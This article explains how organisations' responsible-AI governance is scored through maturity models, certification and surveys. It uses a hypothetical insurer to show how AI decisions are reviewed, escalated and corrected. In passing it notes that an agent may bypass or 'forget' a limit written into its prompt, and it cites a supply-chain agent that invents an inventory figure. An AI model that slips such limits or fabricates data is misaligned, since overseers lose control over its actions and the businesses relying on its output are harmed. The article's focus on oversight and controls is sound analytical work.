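# Responsible-AI governance maturity in organisations, and how AI decisions are reviewed, escalated and corrected

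## What does it mean to say that AI governance lags behind technical capability?

Responsible AI (RAI) is the set of practices by which an organisation tries to make its AI systems safe, fair, lawful and accountable. Most of these practices are routine, such as testing a system before launch, keeping records of its data, monitoring its error rate and giving people a way to complain. Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI to sort applications, score risks and answer customers, and increasingly to carry out tasks without a human operator.

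AI governance is the part of responsible AI that determines who may deploy an AI system, on what conditions, and who answers for it. It consists of roles, rules and decision rights. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives the example of a bank that audits its credit-scoring model for unequal approval and error rates across demographic groups before using it. The audit is a responsible-AI practice, while governance determines who has to read the audit, who can stop the launch because of it, and who is held responsible if nobody does. Stanford HAI's definition of accountability likewise includes legal liability, system ownership, decision rights and escalation routes.

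Consultancies and academics score organisations on these practices using maturity models, which define a series of levels from least to most mature. Many conclude that governance lags behind technical capability, but they do not all mean the same thing by this.

### AI agents and the controls on them

Much of the present worry concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row, such as writing to a database, running code, sending an email or making a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two properties that determine how much an agent can do. An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps towards a goal. An agent can have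 plenty of autonomy and a small action-space. For example, it might be able to search any file on a company's server to diagnose a fault, but not change any of them.

The term "agentic AI" has no settled definition. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* mainly reserves it for systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. IMDA also applies it to single agents. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found technical inaccuracies in every definition. Two managers who answer a survey question about "agentic AI" may therefore have quite different software in mind.

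Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on agentic controls, gives three examples of them: boundaries between the decisions an agent can make independently and those that need human approval, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies in the agent's behaviour, and audit trails that record the full chain of its actions.

Suppose a home insurer lets an AI agent pay small claims. A decision boundary might let the agent pay up to £500 by itself and require a person to approve anything larger. Real-time monitoring might raise an alarm when forty payments in an hour go to the same bank account. The audit trail would record which documents the agent read, which tool it used and what amount it entered, so that an investigator could work out a month later why a customer was paid twice.

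How well a limit holds depends on where the insurer puts it. The insurer could write the £500 limit into the agent's instructions, or build it into the payment system, which would then block any larger transfer that lacked an approval. IMDA recommends enforcing approval at the system level where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. On a questionnaire, both versions would probably count as having a limit.

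### A refused insurance claim

The same invented insurer also uses an AI model to decide household claims. One customer's policy begins on 1 April. Two days later a pipe bursts in her kitchen, and she submits a claim with a plumber's invoice dated 03/04. The model reads the date in the American order, as 4 March, and refuses the claim because that is before the policy began.

Review is a check of an AI decision or action, by a person or another system, before it takes effect or soon after. For example, a clerk might look at a refusal before it goes out, but the clerk may simply agree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A good record makes this worse, and Computer Weekly quotes IMDA's description of the bias as over-trust in a system "that has performed reliably in the past". A related problem is approval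 fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions, so a clerk who has just seen two hundred correct refusals may miss a wrong one.

This clerk notices that the customer's letter dates the leak to April, while the screen gives a date in March. The insurer has a rule that a file with conflicting dates goes to a claims specialist. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority, knowledge or time when a stated trigger occurs, in this case the conflicting dates. Without the rule, the clerk would have to decide alone whether such a small discrepancy justified taking up a colleague's time.

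The specialist wrongly upholds the refusal. Her seniority doesn't help because she works from the same screen as the clerk, which shows the date the model extracted but not the invoice itself. She has also seen many customers give an old leak a more convenient date.

The customer appeals and encloses a statement from the plumber. A different employee opens the original invoice, sees what happened and reverses the decision. The insurer's overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that it reverses, so it excludes customers who gave up after reading the refusal. If fifty customers appeal in a month and the insurer reverses twenty decisions, the rate is 40 per cent.

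Correction means reversing or repairing a wrong decision, or changing the system that made it. Here the insurer pays the claim, and its engineers change how the model reads dates. They also search the past year's refusals for the same mistake, which is the only step that helps customers who never appealed.

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm, though some databases also count near-harm. The OECD's longer definition, which Stanford HAI reproduces, lists injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal duties, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A delayed insurance payment is not obviously on that list, so two insurers with the same faulty model could report different numbers of incidents in good faith.

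### Decisions about people and actions by agents

The refused claim is a decision about a person, like one on credit, a welfare benefit or medical care, while the agent's payment is an action in a computer system, like a change to a company's code. The two have different safeguards. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* makes a similar distinction between AI systems "saying the wrong thing" and "doing the wrong thing".

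A person affected by a decision can help the organisation review and correct it, because she usually learns the outcome, has a reason to object, and may hold evidence that the organisation lacks, as the customer with the plumber did. In Stanford HAI's example, an employer that screens applicants with AI must have a human review every adverse decision, disclose the use of AI, explain the main factors and offer a clear way to ask for reconsideration. This assumes that the decision can wait for a reviewer and that the rejected applicant will speak up. Even when the process works, reversal comes late; if the insurer pays in June, the customer has already spent two months with a ruined kitchen.

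When an AI agent alters code or sends a payment, there may be no affected person to appeal, or that person may find out long afterwards. The action can take effect within seconds, and later actions build on it. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to reorder far too much stock or too little. No one would appeal against that figure, so someone has to find the error in the logs or notice the wrong amount of stock. Correcting it means restoring the old data, cancelling orders and requesting refunds.

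Whether an action can be reversed is therefore important in deciding if a human should review it before the agent takes it. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it cannot recall an email sent to an outside party. Some changes are hard to reverse even when the database entry is easy to undo, because they have already created a contract or a sale. Agents also do too much work, too quickly, for the employer's solution of checking everything. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

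One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For harder faults, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything is done. The agent does not handle security changes or new software releases. Dayos puts these three groups at 60, 30 and 10 per cent of requests. Because Dayos is describing its own system, the case study is better evidence of how such a scheme works than of how well it performs.

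The two categories overlap. IMDA lists hiring and paying grants among the things an agent might do in a biased way, and both are decisions about people. If the insurer let one agent assess a claim, send the refusal and close the file, the insurer would need to give the customer a right of appeal as well as having the payment limit, the alarm and the log.

### Three claims about the lag

One common claim is that, at a given moment, a firm's governance scores lower than its data and technology practices. McKinsey scores firms on five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and agentic AI governance and controls, which was added in 2026. A firm might have clean data and careful testing while nobody has clear authority to switch a model off.

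In McKinsey's model, "technical" refers to a firm's own responsible-AI practices in data and technology, not to how powerful the AI is. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covers the previous round, gives data quality guidelines, defined risk indicators and incident response plans as examples of the practices it scores. A comparable self-assessment from GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators, separates technical controls from the operating model more clearly. The technical controls include managing the risks of inaccurate output, bias and drift (a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change), along with guardrails, monitoring and incident response. The operating model includes oversight, decision-making and roles.

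An insurer that runs an old statistical model on well-kept data and monitors it well could score high on technology, while a rival that uses the most capable agent on the market to handle claims, but does not monitor it, should score low. More capable AI models would not change a firm's score until its practices changed.

A different claim is that governance grows more slowly than the use of AI. EY (2026), another firm that sells governance services, claims in the title of a press release that the implementation of autonomous AI "outpaces oversight". Stanford HAI writes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. For example, the insurer's approval committee might double its capacity from four systems a year to eight while the business departments go from launching five to launching thirty. A low governance score in one year can't show that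 governance is growing more slowly than use. That requires measuring both on at least two dates, and they have no common unit.

McKinsey combines these claims in one sentence. It first compares practices within a firm, where technical and risk management capabilities are advancing, then writes that oversight structures struggle to keep pace with "the rapid expansion of AI use". Lower governance scores support the first comparison, but the second needs separate evidence of how fast AI use has grown.

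People also say that governance lags when organisations have written policies without the working safeguards to match. Gaetano (2026), in *Overconfidence in AI governance means safety takes a back seat to speed*, an article in the trade paper Accounting Today, contrasts the many who are "talking the talk" with the far fewer who are "walking the walk". *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) distinguishes organisational maturity from operational maturity. Organisational maturity is how developed an organisation's policies, roles and processes for responsible AI are. Operational maturity is how many of the safeguards it needs are working in its AI systems. The insurer could have a policy that a clerk checks every refusal, while its claims software sends refusals out at midnight whether or not a clerk has opened the file. A survey question about policies would miss this, so someone would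 have to test the software to find it.

Osmond and Jego address another, separate claim, that law lags behind technology. A firm can govern its agents well even when the statute is outdated, and a new statute does not guarantee that it will.

The claim about scores and the claim about policy describe somewhat different problems. A firm with good technical practices and weak governance has many working safeguards, but nobody has the authority to use them. A firm with good policies and few safeguards has assigned that authority, at least on paper, but lacks the technical means to exercise it. Both problems can exist in one firm, since governance includes real decision rights as well as documents, but they need different remedies. An insurer with the first problem needs to give a named person the power to stop the claims model, while an insurer with the second already has that person and needs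 an engineer to connect the control that stops it.

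## How is responsible-AI maturity scored?

Scoring a firm's maturity means choosing which practices count, defining a series of levels for each, matching the firm to those levels and combining the results into a number. A different choice at any step can move the same firm up or down a level. The measured gap between a firm's policies and its working safeguards therefore depends partly on the scoring method.

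### Origins in software engineering

Maturity models came to AI from software. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began looking for a way to help the US government judge the firms that wrote its software. The institute's *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987) set out five levels, and *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) expanded them into a full model. Philip Crosby had earlier described five stages in a firm's adoption of quality practices, and a team at IBM had adapted them to software.

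At level 1 of the software model (Initial), projects succeed mainly through individual effort. At level 2 (Repeatable), managers track cost and schedule well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects. At level 3 (Defined), the whole organisation works from a documented standard process. At level 4 (Managed), it measures that process and the quality of its products, and at level 5 (Optimizing), it uses the measurements to keep improving. Paulk and colleagues described levels 4 and 5 partly by analogy with other industries because they had few examples of either.

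To reach a level, a firm had to satisfy every "key process area" assigned to that level. Level 2, for example, included project planning and subcontractor management, so a firm that planned well but managed its subcontractors badly could not reach it. Trained teams assessed firms, using a questionnaire as one of their tools. Paulk and colleagues complained that people too often mistook the questionnaire for the model. The large AI surveys rely much more on questionnaires, and they average the answers.

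### McKinsey's four levels

McKinsey scores firms on the five dimensions named earlier, from strategy to agentic controls. Stanford HAI, which ran the survey with McKinsey, defines the four levels as follows:

- **Level 1:** the organisation has developed foundational responsible-AI practices.
- **Level 2:** it is integrating those practices into its work.
- **Level 3:** all necessary practices are in place.
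- **Level 4:** comprehensive and proactive practices are fully operational.

The home insurer from the earlier examples might reach level 1 by writing a rule that a clerk must check every refused claim. At level 2, it would be training the clerks and changing the claims software to enforce the rule. At level 3, the check and everything else the insurer needs would be in place. At level 4, its staff would also look for new kinds of error before any customer complained.

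These definitions leave each firm to judge which practices are "necessary", so an insurer that sees little risk in its claims model could reach level 3 with fewer practices than a more cautious rival. A firm with no practices does not fit level 1, which may be why McKinsey described the scale as running from 0 to 4 in its first round.

The dimensions have also changed. The first round had four, divided into 21 subdimensions, and included "operating model" where the current version has "governance". The text of McKinsey's two articles gives no rule for turning answers into levels and no weights for the dimensions, so an outsider cannot recalculate a firm's score from it.

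The new agentic dimension makes the two rounds harder to compare. Suppose a firm scores 2.5 on each of four dimensions, and McKinsey adds a fifth on which it scores 1.5. With equal weights, the firm's average falls from 2.5 to 2.3 even though its practices haven't changed. If the agentic dimension counts towards the 2026 average, the reported rise from 2.0 to 2.3 could understate the improvement on the older dimensions. The rounds are also easy to confuse because Stanford HAI labels them 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey labels them 2025 and 2026.

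### The Stanford–Accenture model

*Responsible AI in the Global Context*, by researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, includes its questionnaire and scoring rules. Each firm gets two scores from 0 to 100, one for organisational maturity (policies and processes) and one for operational maturity (working safeguards). The same score ranges define the maturity levels for both.

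| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0–12.5 | Limited awareness, with no plans or processes | No mitigation of identified risks in AI systems |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | Aware of the need for governance and assessing options | Limited or no formal safeguards |
| 3. Determined | 37.5–62.5 | Foundational governance | A few safeguards in full use, most ad hoc or in early roll-out |
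| 4. Managed | 62.5–87.5 | Comprehensive measures, with active work to spread them across the firm | A wide range of safeguards in full use across all relevant systems |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5–100 | Established and future-oriented governance | Comprehensive, state-of-the-art safeguards in full use, with continuous monitoring |

For the organisational score, an executive chooses one of five descriptions for each component of governance. The descriptions are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and the firm's score is the average. On monitoring, for example, a firm with no process for watching its AI systems after launch gets 0. General monitoring that isn't specific to responsible AI earns 25, and a central plan that the firm has defined or is rolling out earns 50. A fully working system earns 75, or 100 if the firm also uses it to look continuously for new risks.

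The brackets amount to rounding a score to the nearest level. A component at level 3 is worth 50 points, and the level 3 bracket runs from 37.5 to 62.5. Adjacent brackets share an end point, so a score of exactly 62.5 belongs to both level 3 and level 4.

The text refers to eight components, but the table lists nine: the governance operating model, risk identification, risk assessment and management, risk mitigation, procurement, monitoring and control, cybersecurity, sponsorship by senior leaders, and training. The appendix defines five levels for every component except procurement, for which respondents rate seven separate measures instead of choosing one description. The organisational score therefore probably counts eight components and leaves out procurement. This is hard to confirm because the question numbers in the scoring rules don't match those in the printed questionnaire.

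The question about the risk management framework has a similar flaw, with six possible answers for five levels. The extra answer describes a framework that is in full use but has no dedicated resources to keep it up to date, and the scoring rules don't specify whether it earns 75 or 100.

To score operational maturity, the executive first selects the risks relevant to the firm's AI, such as unreliable output or unfair treatment, and then rates a list of safeguards for each risk. The scale has five steps: not applied, under assessment, used ad hoc, rolling out, and fully operational. A safeguard earns 100 points if it is fully operational, meaning that the firm requires it for all its relevant AI systems, and 0 otherwise. The operational score is the average across the relevant safeguards.

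Unfinished work therefore counts very differently in the two scores. A firm that is still rolling out its risk management framework earns 75 points for that component, and it earns 50 for a monitoring plan at the same stage. If it is still rolling out a test of how its model performs for different demographic groups, which counts as an operational safeguard, it earns nothing for the test.

### A worked example

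The insurer can show how much this matters. Its figures are hypothetical and do not come from the study.

If an insurer's eight organisational components score 75, 75, 75, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 25, the average is 56.25, which puts the insurer at level 3 for organisational maturity.

Suppose also that its executive selects four risks: unreliable output, unfairness, lack of transparency and weak security. The questionnaire lists 20 safeguards for these. The insurer fully uses 5, partly uses 12 (ad hoc or rolling out) and does not use the other 3. Its operational score is 5 × 100 ÷ 20 = 25, which is level 2. The insurer's policies appear to be a full level ahead of its safeguards, with a gap of 31.25 points.

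If partial use instead earns half credit, the 5 complete safeguards still earn 500 points and the 12 partial ones earn 600, for an average of 55. The insurer is then at level 3 on both measures, and the gap has shrunk to 1.25 points even though its AI systems have not changed.

Scoring the five steps for safeguards at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, like the organisational descriptions, could even reverse the gap. If the insurer uses 7 of its partial safeguards ad hoc and is rolling out the other 5, its operational score would be 61.25, higher than its organisational score.

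All-or-nothing scoring is defensible. An insurer that runs security tests on two of its ten models has done nothing to protect the other eight, and a safeguard that is still being rolled out may never be finished. Half credit is also arbitrary, since an ad hoc safeguard could provide anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of the full protection. A strict rule is useful for counting the safeguards a firm has completed.

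*Responsible AI in the Global Context* found far fewer firms at the top operational level than at the top organisational level, and interpreted this as a gap between planning and execution. Such a gap may well exist, but much of its measured size could come from scoring the operational level all-or-nothing and the organisational level more leniently. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to both, or report how many safeguards firms have at each of the five steps.

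The strict rule also fits poorly with the study's own descriptions of the levels. At level 3, a firm has a few safeguards in full use, while most are ad hoc or in early roll-out. This fits the insurer well, but its score puts it at level 2, and it would need 8 of the 20 safeguards in full use to reach level 3. A firm still rolling out all 20 would score 0, the same as a firm that had never considered them.

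Another problem with the denominator is that it covers only the risks a firm recognises. Suppose all 5 of the insurer's complete safeguards concern reliability and security, which have 11 safeguards between them. If the executive had failed to select two real risks, unfairness and lack of transparency, the insurer would have had 5 complete safeguards out of 11, which would have raised its score to about 45, or level 3.

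### What an average hides

Paulk and colleagues describe their five levels as an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels are ranked but the steps between them may differ in size. They expected the step from level 1 to level 2 to take several years in some firms, and later steps to usually take about two years each.

Averaging maturity levels treats the steps between them as equal, which can determine which of two firms scores higher. Suppose firm A is at level 3 on all five of McKinsey's dimensions, while firm B is at level 4 on three and level 1 on two. A's average is 3.0 and B's is 2.8. If the step from level 3 to level 4 is twice as hard as the others, so that level 4 is worth 5 points, B's average rises to 3.4, above A's. Both scoring methods preserve the order of the levels, and nothing in the definitions shows which is right.

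An average also lets strong dimensions compensate for weak ones. If the dimensions have equal weight, an insurer could score 3.5 on data and technology, 3.5 on risk management, 2.0 on strategy, 1.5 on governance and 1.0 on agentic controls. Its average would be 2.3, the same as the average McKinsey reports across firms. Another insurer could score 2.3 on every dimension and have the same average, but the first insurer should worry much more about letting an AI agent pay claims.

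An average across firms also hides how their scores are spread. Ten firms average 2.3 if seven are at level 2 and three at level 3, but also if four are at level 4, one at level 2 and five at level 1. In the first group, nearly all the firms have the same modest problem, whereas half of the second group has barely started. The share of firms that reach a given level is therefore more informative. McKinsey reports that only about 30 per cent reach level 3 or higher in strategy, governance and agentic controls.

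The software model avoided this compensation by requiring organisations to satisfy every key process area at a level. A similar rule for the insurer would base its organisational level on its weakest component. That component scores 25, so the insurer would be at level 2 for both organisational and operational maturity, and the gap between them would disappear again. But this rule also loses information, because a firm with one bad component would get the same grade as a firm with eight.

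An average can still show whether a firm is improving. If the firm answers the same questions each year and improves on most of them without falling back on any, its average will rise under any reasonable way of assigning points to the answers. Averages are much less reliable for detecting small differences between firms or comparing scores calculated under different rules.

### A scale built on the NIST framework

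The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions. Map means identifying an AI system's risks and opportunities, Measure means assessing them, Manage means reducing the risks, and Govern means organising this work across the institution. Manage includes plans for monitoring a system after launch, with ways to appeal or override its decisions and to respond to incidents. The framework recommends practices but has no maturity levels of its own.

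In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) turned NIST's recommendations into a scale of 60 statements under 9 topics. The statements describe actions that an evaluator can verify, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems", rather than making general claims such as "our AI systems are fair". They also sorted the statements by stage of development, so that a firm does not lose marks for failing to monitor a system it has not yet launched.

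An evaluator gives each statement or topic a score from 1 to 5, based on three questions:

- **Coverage:** how much of what NIST recommends does the activity include?
- **Robustness:** is the activity regular, systematic and well resourced, do trained people carry it out, does it adapt to change, and does it involve the main parts of the business?
- **Input diversity:** how wide a range of people inside and outside the firm contribute to it?

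Each of the three answers is low, medium or high, worth 1, 2 or 3 points. A total of 3 gives a score of 1, a total of 4 or 5 gives 2, and a total of 6 or 7 gives 3. A total of 8 gives 4, and the maximum total of 9 gives 5.

Suppose the insurer tests its claims model for accuracy and security but not for fairness, and the evaluator rates coverage as medium. Trained staff run the tests every month with a proper budget, so robustness is high. Nobody has asked customers or consumer groups what could go wrong, so input diversity is low. The total is 6 and the score is 3. Adding every missing test would raise the total to 7 but leave the score at 3, so the insurer cannot get a 4 without consulting more people.

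The evaluator, unlike an executive filling in a survey, must give evidence for each score, such as a company document or first-hand knowledge of the work. The evaluator must also distinguish a lack of evidence that the insurer tests for fairness from evidence that it does not. These requirements make the scores easier to challenge, but scoring this way takes far more work than a questionnaire.

Dotan and colleagues also average the scores, but separately for each function or for each concern, such as privacy or fairness. This keeps some of the pattern of strengths and weaknesses visible. A firm strong on Govern and weak on everything else may not have implemented most of its policies. One strong on Govern and Manage but weak on Map and Measure may be working hard on risks it does not understand.

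They also object to the fixed order of progress in many maturity models. Microsoft's model, for example, puts support from senior management at the last stage. In a small company the founder often starts the work, so this support comes first. Other models start with company-wide policy, and one start-up told Dotan and colleagues it feared a low score because it had good practices but had not written them down. They also see a conflict of interest when large technology firms define good governance, since the same firms lobby over how governments regulate it.

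Their own scale has weaknesses, which they acknowledge. They expect scores to vary widely between evaluators, because people will disagree about what counts as evidence or high coverage. They tried the scale out with start-up leaders, investors and ethics specialists before publication but did not use it to survey firms, so a firm that scores 3 cannot tell whether its score is unusual. The scale also rates what a firm does about fairness, not how fair its decisions are. A firm could hold regular, well-funded and inclusive reviews of a model that keeps refusing valid claims.

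### A health check with no total score

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, go further and reject a total score. Two of them had published a five-level ladder for the use of AI in software engineering. They then helped interview 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and government, and concluded that a single ladder hid most of the differences between organisations.

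Their replacement is a "health check" with eight dimensions, each scored on five levels. Five dimensions concern the system: how much authority AI agents have, how the organisation checks their work, how much it can trust its data, how well it isolates AI from the rest of the system, and whether anyone can trace and understand what the system does. The other three are governance, human oversight, and whether staff keep the skills to supervise AI.

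The levels for human oversight are:

1. **None:** the organisation accepts AI outputs without systematic review.
2. **Reactive:** people intervene after they detect a problem.
3. **Human-in-the-loop:** people review outputs at defined points before anything happens.
4. **Human-on-the-loop:** people monitor the AI and intervene only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk.
5. **Strategic:** people set the aims, limits and procedures for exceptions, and the AI works within them under limited supervision.

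Human checking increases up to level 3 and then decreases. If the insurer replaced a clerk's approval of each payment with an alarm for unusual ones, it would move from level 3 to level 4. That might be sensible for small payments with a reliable alarm but reckless for large ones, so Bosch and colleagues insist that a higher level is not inherently better. An ordinary maturity scale would give the insurer a higher score in either case.

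In their view, the fit between the dimensions is what matters. They propose that an organisation is in danger when its agents have more authority than its checks, data, isolation and oversight can support. In the opposite case, it is burdened with controls it doesn't need. One bank in the study requires human review for all its AI systems, although they only assist staff. The interviewee accepted that this held the bank back but considered the lower risk worth it.

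This is a better way to think about agents than a single ladder, but it is still a hypothesis, because Bosch and colleagues have not tested whether well-matched organisations have fewer failures. They also inferred several of the upper levels from where interviewees thought things were heading, and nobody described level 5 oversight as already in operation. The dimensions leave out fairness because it was not a main concern in the interviews, so the health check would be a poor guide to the insurer's decisions about customers. It also gives no total score, so it can't produce the rankings and yearly averages that make surveys easy to report.

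In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) set out a five-level maturity scale for employees' use of personal AI accounts for work. Their coverage score counts only technical controls, and is the share of seven kinds that a firm has active. A level 3 firm has three of the seven, or 43 per cent, and a level 4 firm has six. They describe governance and training only in words, because weighting these would "manufacture unsupported precision". This makes it clearer what the score measures, but because governance is left out, a firm could reach 100 per cent with nobody in charge.

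### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to direct its AI work. An organisation that wants a certificate decides which of its activities the system will cover, then pays an outside certification body to audit that system against the standard's requirements. The auditor examines records and interviews staff. The organisation must fix any serious shortfall before it gets the certificate.

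A certificate therefore shows only whether a firm meets the requirements, whereas a maturity score places it on a scale. Two certified insurers may differ greatly in how far they exceed the requirements, and an insurer that narrowly fails gets no certificate, just like one that never sought one. In one respect certification is closer to the old software model than to the AI surveys, because excellent risk assessments cannot make up for having no internal audit. An outside auditor also makes the judgement, rather than one of the firm's own executives, although the firm pays the auditor.

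An organisation can use a standard without being certified against it. In the latest survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36 per cent of respondents said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 33 per cent said the same of NIST's framework. Some of the 36 per cent may have used ideas from the standard without having an audit, and NIST does not certify firms against its framework.

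A certificate's scope matters as much as its existence. The insurer could obtain one for its fraud-detection team alone, while the model that misread the date on the plumber's invoice is used in the claims department. Even if the certificate covered that department, the auditor would have checked whether the insurer had a process for finding and correcting such errors, not which of the model's refusals were wrong.

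## How far does governance trail technology in firms?

Surveys provide the strongest evidence for the claim that firms have more policies than working safeguards. They also provide fairly good evidence that many firms give AI agents more authority than they can supervise. They provide the least support for the claim most often made in headlines, that governance is growing more slowly than the use of AI, because almost nobody has measured it.

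Nearly all the figures come from managers describing their own employers, and most of the sponsors sell services or software meant to improve AI governance. McKinsey, Deloitte, EY and Grant Thornton advise firms on AI governance, Schellman audits their compliance, and WitnessAI sells software for monitoring and controlling AI use.

### Governance and technology within the same firm

The main evidence comes from McKinsey, which surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Their organisations scored 2.3 out of 4 on average, up from 2.0 in the previous round. If the average kept rising by 0.3 a year, it would reach level 3 (all necessary practices in place) in 2028, but the later steps could easily take longer.

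Only about 30 per cent of firms reached level 3 in strategy, governance or agentic controls. In a sample of 500, that leaves roughly 350 firms without everything they need in each area. McKinsey sees more progress in data and technology and in risk management, but its written findings give no figures for those two dimensions, so readers can't work out the size of the gap from them. The gap would hardly matter if 35 per cent of firms reached level 3 in data and technology, but if 60 per cent did, twice as many firms would have their technical practices in place as had the governance to go with them.

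Stanford HAI gives regional averages for the same two rounds, which it labels 2024 and 2025. The survey had no respondents in China.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific (with India, without China) | 2.2 | 2.5 | +0.3 |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Latin America | 1.8 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| North America | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 |

North America fell from second place to joint last, even though the companies that build the most capable AI models are mostly based there. The scores mainly describe firms that use AI, so a region's lead in building it doesn't guarantee a high governance score. Technology, media and telecommunications firms lead the industry rankings along with financial services firms, and McKinsey attributes this to their stronger risk management and data foundations.

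Governance and agentic controls trail data and technology in every region, which McKinsey interprets as a consistent global gap. The questionnaire could produce the same pattern if level 3 is harder to reach on governance than on data. Suppose a firm reaches level 3 on data by adopting quality guidelines, but reaches level 3 on governance only when every department accepts a central committee's veto. Governance would then score lower in every region. Firms everywhere answered the same questions, so consistency across regions can't rule this out.

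The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is less vulnerable to this problem because the scores in both rounds cover largely the same dimensions. However, some of the improvement could come from a different mix of firms. The previous round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, and McKinsey does not present the two rounds as following the same firms.

### Governance and the spread of AI agents

McKinsey's separate yearly survey of firms' AI use, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), found that 40 per cent of large firms are scaling AI agents, or extending them beyond trials, up from 27 per cent.

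The use of agents rose by almost half, while the average maturity score rose by 15 per cent. These two rates are hard to compare. The maturity levels are only a ranking, so percentage growth in the score means very little, and the score covers all of responsible AI, much of which has nothing to do with agents. A fairer test would compare growth in the use of agents with growth in the controls on them, but McKinsey first scored those controls in the 2026 round, so it has no earlier figure.

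The two surveys allow a rough comparison at a single date, although they cover different populations. The 40 per cent of firms scaling agents refers to large firms only, unlike the 30 per cent that have reached level 3 in agentic controls. If both percentages applied to the same population, at least a quarter of the firms scaling agents would be below that level.

In Deloitte's *State of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,235 leaders, only 21 per cent reported mature governance of AI agents. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Shows AI Adoption Racing Ahead of Governance Readiness* adds that nearly three-quarters of organisations plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, and that 85 per cent expect to customise them for their own business.

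This compares present governance with future use. A firm that plans to launch its first agent in 18 months does not need mature controls on agents today, although it should have started building them. Firms may also deploy agents later than planned, which would give them more time to prepare than the comparison suggests. GRC Report notes that only 25 per cent of Deloitte's respondents had moved at least 40 per cent of their AI pilots into production, while more than half expected to reach that point within three to six months.

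Other surveys simply ask managers whether governance is falling behind. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes an IBM survey in which 77 per cent of technology executives said that AI adoption had outpaced governance. Executives are well placed to notice this, but they gave impressions rather than measurements, and many of them will have read other surveys with the same conclusion.

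EY and the research firm Oxford Economics collected more useful evidence by asking 1,754 senior business and government leaders both what their organisations' agents may do and what controls are in place. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 per cent gave agents authority to take or approve decisions material to the business. Agents could start financial transactions at 21 per cent of the organisations, and sign and carry out contracts at 19 per cent. Only 6 per cent had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

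Since the same people answered both questions, at least 35 per cent of these organisations must let agents make or approve material decisions without that full set of controls. This is probably the best evidence that governance of agents lags behind their use, but it comes from a single date, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

The 6 per cent is so low partly because EY counts only organisations with the full chain of controls. If half of all organisations had each of three capabilities, independently of the others, only an eighth would have all three. Individual controls are much more common. EconoTimes reports that 52 per cent have real-time oversight of most or all agents, and 65 per cent can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. The 35 per cent that can't are arguably a greater worry than the 94 per cent without the full chain, because an emergency stop is about the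 most basic control there is. EY also has a commercial reason to emphasise the full chain. Its press release, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), associates connected controls with lower costs.

WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) gives a similar figure for monitoring. The Harris Poll surveyed 300 senior decision-makers in spring 2026, 100 of them top executives and 200 vice presidents. Among organisations using or piloting agents, 49 per cent had continuous monitoring, but only 18 per cent said their security team had formally inventoried and approved every agent.

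Together, these two answers imply that at least 31 per cent of the organisations with agents monitor them continuously without having inventoried and approved them all. Some of these organisations may know about every agent but be behind on approvals. Others may be monitoring only the agents they know about, in which case the 49 per cent figure overstates how much agent activity is monitored.

### Policies and working safeguards

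A company can have an AI governance policy without being able to enforce it, as an EY survey released on 15 September 2026 illustrates. The respondents were 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the survey by an adviser on AI governance, reports that 98 per cent of the companies had formal AI governance policies, but 26 per cent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. At least 24 per cent, or about 50 of the 202, must therefore have had a policy without being able to detect this kind of breach.

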